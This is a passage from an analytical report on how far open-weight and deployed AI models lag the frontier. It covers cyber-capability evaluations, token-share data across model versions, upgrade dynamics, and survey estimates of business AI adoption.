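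a + δG

Here, a is the progress the follower makes through its own research, G is its distance behind the leader, and δ is the share of that distance it closes each month by picking up the leader's knowledge. Gan sets δ at 10.6%, so a follower 100 units behind gains about 10.6 units a month from the leader's knowledge, while a follower 10 units behind gains about 1.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind, and copying initially supplies 81% of its progress. If the leader stopped work completely, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, twice its lag, because it would have to do more and more of the remaining research itself. If it had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months.

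A six-month lag means the follower is where the leader was six months ago, not that a leader who paused would lose its lead in six months. Gan's numbers are weak evidence about how quickly AI knowledge spreads, because the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the 10.6% to fit them.

### How to measure a lag

The basic way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between their release dates. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which matched its scores on several tests, on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those tests was 4.3 months.

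That example comes from *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 study by the team that runs WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The study sets thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open model did.

A lag of 4.3 months could be assigned to September 2024, as the time others would take to match that month's best model, or to January 2025, as the age of the frontier performance that open models had just reached. People planning ahead usually want to know how long today's best model will go unmatched, but nobody can measure that until another model matches it. All current estimates therefore measure the lag back from the open model, so they won't show any recent slowdown among open developers until those developers catch up.

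Missing results can also distort the measured lag. It looks too short if nobody tested the first closed model that could have passed a threshold, and too long if nobody tested the first open one. The WeirdML team had Claude Opus 4.7 judge, for each threshold, whether the apparent first models were plausibly the real ones, then overruled it in several cases where they thought it was too strict. Luck also matters, because the first model to pass a threshold is often one that scored a little better than it usually would. Testers generally run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at an early lucky score.

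### The AI Security Institute's cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed study of a single dangerous ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers two Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro from April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June.

AISI first used 70 narrow tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, attacking a website or breaking encryption. A technically minded person with little security experience could typically solve 18. Another 25 require one to three years of experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

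GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months before it. GLM-5.2 matched the two February models at all four levels of difficulty, though the top level had only eight tasks, which is limited evidence. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens and found the same closest matches.

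Real attackers have to use many such skills in sequence, so AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. The one it describes in detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On this simulated network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't a frontier model when it came out. AISI found broadly similar results on its other simulated networks.

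AISI combined the two kinds of test and reported a lag of 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag seems to have shortened, but the new figure is based on two models, and AISI has published only the range for the earlier models.

AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks had no defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so they probably look slightly weaker than they are.

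In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. AISI says its result doesn't predict how soon an open model will match the April ones, which is what defenders counting on the lag as preparation time most need to know. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. That is consistent with AISI's finding, since GLM-5.2 matched the frontier as of February, and closed models had moved well past that by June.

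The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 on narrow tasks that both always solved. An attacker who waits five months for the open model can therefore make far more attempts on the same budget.

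### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI has measured the lag several times, for different groups of models and abilities. The table lists its results alongside those of AISI and the WeirdML team.

| Source and date | Comparison with the closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that run on one gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models on the ECI since 2023 | 3 months |
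| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models on the ECI since January 2026 | 4 months |
| WeirdML team, May 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| WeirdML team, May 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
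| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |

Results differ most between public and private benchmarks. Anyone can read a public benchmark's questions, so they may end up in a model's training data, and developers can deliberately train for that style of question. *Interconnects*, a newsletter on AI research, suspects that the leading Chinese open-model developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American ones, because they want to appear right behind the frontier. It also calls their models strong and rejects the idea that their results come merely from overfitting.

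Private tests also have problems, which would make the private gap look too large. People who run these tests often use outside companies to host open models, because they don't want to send their questions to the developer, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private benchmark, and closed developers may have seen parts of another, ARC-AGI, when their models took the test. Still, developers may also train for the general kind of task that appears in private tests, and closed developers have more business customers to learn from. The WeirdML team therefore guess that the gap in real work is even larger than 8 to 10 months, but they call this speculation, and no measurement of lags in real work exists to check it.

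For the graphics-card figure, Epoch AI looked only at open-weight models that fit in the memory of a card costing under $2,500, because the best ones are too large for a home computer. In practice that meant models with up to about 40 billion parameters, stored at reduced precision. The lag was 6.3 months on one composite index, a little over seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on a ranking based on which answers people prefer. The last figure may be the most informative for ordinary users, since small models are especially likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI assumed fairly short conversations. Long reasoning takes up more memory, so the model itself would have to be smaller and the lag would be longer.

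AISI's July estimate of the cyber lag, 4 to 7 months, overlaps with Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months, which used different tests and a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A slightly longer lag in October would be expected after the closed models' jump in April, but two measurements made so differently can't establish a trend.

Researchers also disagree about whether open models are catching up. The WeirdML team find that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (another composite of many tests), shows the gap peaking at almost ten months in December 2024 and then shrinking to between two and three and a half months. The December peak is DeepSeek's V3, and the low a month later is DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A trend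 line that starts at R1 instead of V3 is therefore likely to show the gap growing rather than shrinking.

The rise in Epoch AI's estimate of the lag from three months to four is also too small to count as a trend. The 90% interval around the October 2025 estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI averaged the lag differently for the second estimate.

A reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability in 2026 is about six months, with a range of four to ten. The low end fits tests that developers could prepare for, and the high end fits unfamiliar tasks.

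### Eight points or four months

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 ECI points. These figures appear to conflict, because the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point rise takes almost seven months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's rule for deciding that an open model has caught up. Every ECI score is an estimate, so Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times, using a new random resample of the benchmark results each time. If the open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up. An open model can therefore count as caught up even if it is probably worse. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

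The remaining month or so is probably due to the frontier rising in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November. The frontier stayed near GPT-5's level until Gemini 3 Pro, so even under the stricter rule, the lag starts in November and lasts five months. If the frontier had climbed smoothly between those two models, it would have passed 151.6 in late September, almost seven months before Kimi K2.6.

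A new frontier release can also widen the gap in points while barely changing the lag in months. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model in Epoch AI's data was 6 points ahead. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 8 points, but the lag had grown by only three days. A backward-looking lag doesn't measure how far the frontier has just moved, so the gap in points is worth reporting alongside it.

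The six-month figure suits someone who wants to know when an open model has clearly reached a given level. The four-month figure is the age of the newest frontier model that the open model could plausibly equal. It may be better for a cautious assessor, who would rather prepare too early than too late.

### The unreleased frontier

All these estimates count from a closed model's release, so they leave out the time its developer kept it in-house. For example, OpenAI first published results for o3 on 20 December 2024 and released the model on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than o3 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release but thirteen months after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI must have had a working version before the announcement.

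Comparing only released models also makes the current gap look too small. Epoch AI can score a model only if enough public benchmark results exist for it, and it notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The 8-point gap is between the best open-weight model and the best closed model with a score. The gap to the best privately run model is at least as large, but nobody outside those companies has the data to measure it.

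## Which model versions are in use

Most people use neither the best closed model nor the best open-weight one, so we can learn little about the systems in use from the lag between those two. How far the average deployed system is behind the frontier depends heavily on whether we average over users, tokens, firms or decisions.

A system can be behind the frontier because its model is old, or because its model is new but was built to be cheap. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is behind because of its age, while GPT-6 Luna, from October 2026, was already behind on the day it came out. Upgrading more often closes only the part of the gap that comes from age.

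### Counting users

Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of ChatGPT users had a paid subscription in April 2025 and that the other 95% mostly used GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The paying share had probably been falling. Press reports put it at 6 million of 110 million users (5.5%) in January 2024 and 20 million of 500 million (4%) in April 2025.

Epoch AI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who pay is out of date, but even if that share had doubled to 10%, more than a billion of the 1.2 billion weekly users would still be on the free plan, which uses GPT-6 Luna. The typical user therefore gets a recent model from the cheaper end of the range, and the model's age varies little between users.

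### Counting tokens

Software developers who want to use several companies' models often go through a gateway, a service that passes each request to the model they choose. OpenRouter is one of the largest, and it publishes weekly token counts for its most popular models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, 2026) is a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic.

The best-known estimate from this data is that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the state of the art. To produce it for *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) looked up the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores of the models named in OpenRouter's weekly ranking. A model counted as near the state of the art if it scored within 10% of the best named model that week.

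Tunguz published the figure in August 2026, but its data run from November 2025 to late May 2026, before Anthropic's Fable 5 came out. The share of tokens near the top fell from 17.5% in the first thirteen weeks to 14.6% in the last thirteen. Tokens counted as below the state of the art can come from recent models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, was about a month old in the final week but scored only 80% as high as the leader.

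The best model on OpenRouter's list can also be well behind the best model anywhere. In the week of 10 August, Tunguz put the average token about 10% behind the leader on the list and about 23% behind the best model in Artificial Analysis's catalogue. Those figures imply that the list's leader was about 14% behind the frontier. When the leader is behind the frontier, the method counts too many tokens as near the state of the art.

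A larger bias works in the other direction. OpenRouter's figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as Tunguz acknowledges, and also exclude people who use those developers' own apps. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, its business customers use the same frontier models in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. If OpenRouter handled a tenth of all tokens, and half of the rest went to models near the frontier, only 53% of all tokens would be below the line, not 84%. These proportions are invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones without token counts by model from the big developers.

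Ramp, a corporate card and expense company, also has data on direct purchases. In September 2026, its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that frontier models such as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol made up 45% of the tokens Ramp's business customers used, down from a peak of 53% in August. Those models cost more, so their share of spending is higher. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, put that share at 69.5% in October, when the group also included OpenAI's Astra.

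Ramp appears to group models by product line, so its frontier share may include some older versions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic models in July. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of that spending and the older Opus 4.6 for 6.9%.

A few heavy users also dominate any average of tokens or spending. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and these are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall.

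### How fast tokens move to new versions

Epoch AI found in 2025 that almost all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter moved to the newest one within two months. This is compatible with the 84% figure because Epoch AI looked only at how customers moved among Anthropic's models, while Tunguz compared models from every developer. Some programmers can upgrade from one Anthropic model to the next within weeks while others stick to cheap models and never use Anthropic's.

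The cloud company Vercel also runs a gateway and has seen customers switch models at similar speeds. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the traffic to Anthropic's Sonnet line in its first full month. The older versions remained available, so customers moved by choice. In November, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reported Vercel's finding that a model's half-life was six weeks and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old.

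Many of those new models are cheap. DeepSeek's V4 Flash handled nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens in July, more than any other model, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*. All of DeepSeek's models together had handled less than 1% in April. Over the same three months, open-weight models' combined share rose from 11% to 36%. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that this share reached 56% in August, though those models accounted for only 14% of spending. Tokens on Vercel's gateway are therefore typically handled by very new models that are often well behind the frontier.

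Customers are slower to switch to a better model when it costs much more. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most expensive model by far. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the August edition of its AI index, found that a month after release, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about half as much per token and accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Ramp thinks Fable 5's true share is probably lower, because the firms in this sample are more technical than those in its usual one. By late August, two months after the release, Fable 5's share of spending had stalled at 11%, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026).

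Other data give Fable 5 a much larger share. Vantage's *Model index* (2026), from a company that tracks cloud bills, covers the first two weeks of August:

| Model | Share of all AI spending | Developers using it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.6% | 10,570 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% | 3,224 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.4% | 6,809 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.3% | 13,463 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 4,335 |

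Fable 5 took about a third of the spending on Anthropic's leading models in Vantage's data, three times its share in Ramp's. The two companies have different customers, and Vantage's index covers a lot of spending on coding tools. A gap that large is a good reason not to treat any one company's data as representative of the market. Even within Vantage's data, the ranking depends on the unit. Fable 5 has almost three times as much spending as Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 has four times as many developers. Opus 5 took first place by spending within three weeks of its release on 24 July.

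### Counting firms

Old versions appear much more often in counts of firms than in counts of usage. For its *State of AI Engineering*, Datadog, which sells software for monitoring applications, examined records from more than a thousand customers whose applications call language models. In March 2026, 22% of these organisations used GPT-4o and 19% used Claude Sonnet 4.5, about as many as used the newer GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6.

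GPT-4o was also the most common model in the requests Datadog examined that month, almost two years after its release. It came out a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then the best closed model and scores 130 on the ECI. The frontier had reached 156 by February 2026, so GPT-4o was probably at least 25 points behind.

These organisations add new models while keeping old ones running. Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of them in its first month, and more than 70% now use three or more models. On Vercel's gateway, teams that make 1,000 to 10,000 requests a month regularly use three models on average, and those that make over 10 million use 35. The newest, oldest and most heavily used models at such a firm can all be different, and a survey that asks only whether the firm uses the latest model covers only the newest.

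Even on Vercel, where tokens move quickly to new models, older models remain common when each team counts equally. According to Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026), 15.4% of teams used Claude Haiku 5.5 between mid-August and mid-November, and 10.2% used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was about a year old. In the same period, 7.0% used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, and 3.7% of all teams used it as their main model.

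Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, had the largest share of teams, at 19.0%. According to Vercel's *TypeSafe AI's Jev now available on AI Gateway*, developers use it for classification, routing and scoring. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which dates from January 2024, had 8.5%. It turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning. An assessor who lists only general-purpose chat models will miss both.

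Datadog's and Vercel's customers all build their own AI applications, and Datadog warns that its customers use cloud services more than most firms do. Firms that buy finished software that includes a model may not know which model version it uses.

### Counting decisions

The share of decisions each version makes or influences would be the most useful number for assessing risk. Nobody counts decisions across the economy, and token counts are a poor substitute because some tasks use far more tokens than others. In April 2026, 22.2% of requests on Vercel's gateway ended with the model calling a tool, such as a database or a program. Those requests used 58.9% of the tokens, or about five times as many per request as the others.

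Suppose a bank's programmers use two million tokens in one coding session on a frontier model. On the same day, an old model screens 1,000 loan applications at 500 tokens each. The frontier model has processed 80% of the bank's tokens, even though the old model handled all the applicants. If the bank screened them with a regression formula instead, the screening would use no tokens.

GPT-4o ranks first by number of requests in Datadog's records. This is more worrying than its share of tokens would be, because the number of requests is closer to the number of decisions. But it is still a rough measure, since a request to tidy up an email counts as much as a request to make a decision.

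Vercel's figures only partly support its claim that firms pay more per token for higher-stakes work, which would put better models on that work. Back-office agents, one of its high-stakes examples, used 15% of tokens and accounted for 6% of costs. Personal assistants, its low-stakes example, used 40% of tokens and accounted for 20% of costs. The back-office work was therefore about a fifth cheaper per token, so an assessor can't assume that consequential decisions run on the best models.

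### Which models researchers use

Scientific papers offer a longer record than any gateway. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cite them. Writing u(τ) for a model's use at age τ, the study defines two quantities:

time to peak = the age τ* at which u(τ) is highest

lifespan = the length of the unbroken period around τ* in which u(τ) ≥ ½ u(τ*)

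If a model's use peaks at 200 papers in its second year, and at least 100 papers use it in each year from its first to its fourth, its time to peak is two years and its lifespan is about three.

Researchers often cite a model without using it, so Trišović used GPT-4.1-mini to classify the sentences around each citation. A paper counted only if the model was part of the method that produced its results, and 22,504 papers met that test. In a check against hand-labelled sentences, GPT-4.1-mini wrongly counted 6% of background mentions as use and identified 58% of real uses. Trišović compares each model only with its own peak, which reduces the effect of the missed uses, but they would still distort the result if GPT-4.1-mini missed a larger share in some years than in others.

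Trišović then fitted an inverted-U curve to each group of models by release year. Models from 2019 peaked 4.0 years after release, those from 2020 after 3.4 years, those from 2021 after 2.9, those from 2022 after 2.0 and those from 2023 after 1.5. Across the 57 models with a clear peak, each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. Release year predicted both much better than did model size, architecture or whether the weights were open.

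The 2023 figure is the least reliable because the data end in 2025, which gives models from 2023 only three annual counts, at ages of about 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 years. The data would miss any later peak, and Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising, so the recent models that remain tend to be those with short lifespans. When Trišović tested for this bias by dropping the models with the shortest records, the trend weakened only modestly. Lifespans have therefore probably shortened, even if 1.5 years is too low.

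Papers also take months to write and publish, so if a model peaks in the literature at 18 months, its laboratory use may have peaked well before that. But researchers may stop citing an old model once it has become a routine part of their software, which makes its use seem to end earlier than it did.

### Why old versions stay in use

Price is the simplest reason not to use the newest and best model. In mid-August, six models handled 80% of the tokens in OpenRouter's named ranking. Tunguz calculated that they cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5, and scored about 77% as high as the frontier. Someone who needs to sort customer emails may not benefit from paying the extra $19.50 per million tokens. Firms have told Ramp that they now set cheaper models as the company-wide default because those models perform well enough.

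Cost is a better explanation for choosing cheap models than for keeping old ones, since the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. A firm running GPT-4o in 2026 could probably get something better for less, but the work of checking a replacement often stops it from switching. Datadog points out that the same instructions and tools can produce different results on a different model. A hospital that has tested its triage assistant on 5,000 past cases would have to run them again, look into every changed answer and perhaps rewrite the instructions, and the savings may not cover that work.

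Switching models is harder still when a firm has stored a model's output. The numbers one embedding model produces aren't comparable with another's, so a company that replaces text-embedding-3-small has to process its whole archive again. That may be why so many of Vercel's teams still use it.

Some users stay with a model because it suits them. In *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which worked on the OpenRouter study, compared groups of users by when they first tried a model. It found that the earliest group can stay longer than later ones. The firm explains that people who need a particular task done adopt the first model that can do it and then have little reason to leave, while those who arrive later are more often just experimenting.

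People can also become attached to the way a model talks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. A better model at the same price would not have persuaded these users to switch, because they weren't choosing based on test scores or price.

### What removes old versions

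A closed model goes out of use for good when its developer deprecates it, which means announcing its withdrawal and then switching it off. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. Datadog noted that GPT-4o was still the most common model in its customers' requests after that, because companies were using it in their own products through the API.

Deprecation limits how old a closed model in use can be, and it forces deployers to revalidate their systems on the developer's schedule. Trišović worries that this harms science, because researchers can no longer repeat experiments that used a closed model once its developer retires or quietly changes it. Wealthy laboratories can afford to revalidate their methods every year or two, but poorer ones may struggle to.

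Developers cannot shut off copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. This helps researchers repeat experiments, but it also keeps old flaws and old safety training in use. Download counts from sites such as Hugging Face are a weak guide to how many old copies are running. A model downloaded once can handle millions of requests or none, and automated systems may download the same file again every time they start.

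### How upgrade habits determine the gap

A simple model shows how these habits add up. Suppose each user upgrades to the frontier at random times, on average once a year, and a recent upgrade makes the next one neither more nor less likely. The share of users whose model is more than a years old is then:

P(age > a) = e^(−λa)

Here λ is the number of upgrades per year. With λ = 1, the average age is one year, and e^(−1), or 37%, of users have a model more than a year old. The frontier has been gaining 14 ECI points a year, so the average model in use is 14 points behind.

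The result depends heavily on the assumption that people upgrade at random times. If everyone upgraded exactly once a year, on dates spread evenly through the year, ages would range from zero to twelve months and average six. The next table compares this with other upgrade habits. In the last row, half of users upgrade at random every two months on average and half every 22 months, so the average interval across users is still a year.

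| Upgrade pattern | Average gap | Median gap | Over one year old | Over three years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly once a year | 7 points | 7 points | 0% | 0% |
| At random, once a year on average | 14 points | 10 points | 37% | 5% |
| The same, but developers retire models at two years | 10 points | 8 points | 27% | 0% |
| Half of users fast, half slow | 14 points | 4 points | 29% | 10% |

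The last row is probably the most realistic, given how differently Vercel's and Datadog's customers behave. The median user is only four points behind, so a survey of typical users would show little lag. But one user in ten has a model more than three years old, which would put them about 42 points or more behind. Deprecation mostly helps these users, since it hardly affects the half who upgrade fastest.

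Users who upgrade to a cheap model don't reach the frontier even on the day they switch. If the new model starts d points behind, the average gap becomes:

average gap = 14/λ + d

GPT-5.6 Luna was about six points below Fable 5 when OpenAI made it the free default in August. Someone who moved to a model like that once a year, at random, would be 20 points behind on average.

For developers on Vercel's gateway, model age adds very little to the gap. If a half-life of six weeks means that half of a model's traffic moves to a new model every six weeks, the average age is about nine weeks, which adds just over two points. Nearly all of their gap comes from choosing cheap models, and they could close it in an afternoon by paying more. An organisation that last changed its model in 2024 could afford a better one but hasn't done the testing needed to switch. An open-weight copy that nobody maintains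 is never upgraded, so its gap grows by another 14 points every year.

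## How far organisations and high-stakes sectors have adopted AI

A firm can use the newest model and still work much as it did before. If a bank buys chatbot accounts for 5,000 employees, some will use theirs to tidy up emails and some will never log in. To change how it lends, the bank would have to choose which step the model takes over, connect the model to its records, rewrite the procedure and decide who is responsible when a loan is wrongly refused.

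Many companies have stopped partway through adopting AI. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) recounts how a human-resources executive at a dinner described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of the value the spending had created. A workplace consultant told Peck that AI had sped up writing code but not working out what to do with it.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that 89% of respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one business function. But 44% of those organisations are scaling it across the enterprise, and the rest are still experimenting or running pilots. Only 37% of respondents credit AI with any improvement in operating profit, about the same as in 2025. The profit figure reflects respondents' opinions, since nobody knows what the same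 firms would have earned without AI.

### Who counts as an adopter

Survey estimates of the share of businesses that have adopted AI range from a fifth to nine-tenths, largely because the surveys count different things. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares three of the main measures and warns against averaging them.

The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives an AI adoption rate of 19.8% for the period ending 3 May. The rate had reached 24.6% by 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the bureau broadened its question that month from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function.

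Ramp's index counts payments by Ramp's customers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives in its Survey of Business Uncertainty. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares that survey with the Census data. The polling company Gallup asks workers about themselves, and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp) reports the results.

| Measure | Who is counted | What counts as adoption | Result |
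|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | US businesses, each counting once | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| Gallup | US workers | Using AI in one's own role | 52%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Ramp AI Index | US businesses that pay through Ramp | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US firms, weighted by number of employees | An executive's report that the firm uses AI | 78%, November 2025 |
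| McKinsey survey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue | Regular use in at least one function | 89%, May to June 2026 |

Company size explains part of the spread. According to Allen, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. They also adopt AI more often. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) used Census data released in October to calculate an average adoption rate of 40.7% for these large firms over the six latest surveys.

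Allen thinks that differences in firm size account for a considerable share of the gap between the Census figure and the executives' figure. Census Bureau data suggest a smaller share. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employees. The executives' figure for about the same time was 78%, so weighting closes 14 points of a 60-point gap. The rest must come from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to say they use AI, and that the Census survey may lead firms to think only of substantial uses.

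The Census figure probably undercounts firms where anyone uses AI. In another survey, in November 2025, 41% of American workers said they used generative AI at work. If that is right, at least 41% of workers must be at firms where somebody uses AI, yet the Census Bureau's employee-weighted figure is 32%. When the bureau asked separately whether workers used AI in their tasks, the weighted figure rose to 41%. Even that is consistent with the worker survey only if everyone at those firms uses AI. Some managers evidently don't know that their staff use AI, or don't count it as use by the firm.

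Ramp's figure also misses free tools and counts unused subscriptions, and Ramp's customers are not typical businesses. Ramp's and the Census Bureau's estimates are closer on growth than on levels. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) put Ramp's rate for March at 50.4% and the Census Bureau's at 18.9%, so both had risen by between five and six points by early autumn. Ramp changed its method in the meantime, so the similar growth may be partly luck.

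People often drop these qualifications when they repeat the numbers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports Ramp's result as covering "more than half of all businesses". NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 78% of American businesses use AI, but Allen describes the same figure as the share of the labour force working at businesses that use it. For the share of firms that have adopted AI, Allen recommends the Census figure, which is now about a quarter.

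### How much working time involves AI

The share of working hours that involve AI is a better guide to how much work has changed. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, ran the first nationally representative American survey of this kind in August 2024. Their estimate that 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved AI is still widely quoted, but it is more than two years old.

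FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that generative AI assisted 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, the current figure from the same economists' quarterly survey. The series starts at 4.1% in late 2024, already above the top of the August range, so the two estimates probably differ in method as well as date. The newer series is approximate because Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, use the midpoint of whichever range of hours a respondent picks.

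Most of the growth in hours of use came from new users. The share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% over roughly the same period, an increase of 39%. Time per user, calculated by dividing hours by users, rose by only about 11%, from 14.5% of working hours to 16.1%, or a little over half an hour in a 40-hour week. Respondents also estimated that AI saved 2.2% of all working hours, or about 20 minutes for every hour they used it.

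AI use is also limited within most jobs. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) summarises a study in which nearly 14,000 workers reported which of their occupation's main tasks they performed, and which of those AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI's help by more than half of the people who perform them.

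Measuring AI adoption by the working hours people spend using it works well for chatbots but can miss automated systems. A model that screens loan applications overnight takes up nobody's working time, so a survey of workers could show no AI use in a lending department where the model handles every application.

### Old methods behind important decisions

The best-known argument that AI is adopted slowly in high-stakes work is made in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It draws on a list of about 50 applications that they had helped compile for an earlier paper. Organisations use these applications to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, and make decisions about those people based on the predictions. Examples include predicting crime, insurance claims and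 the mistreatment of children.

Most of the applications use regression, which combines a small number of hand-picked factors, such as age and previous arrests, into a score. Few use more complex methods such as random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. None use transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in these areas, diffusion "lags decades behind innovation". They attribute this mainly to safety, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave in every situation.

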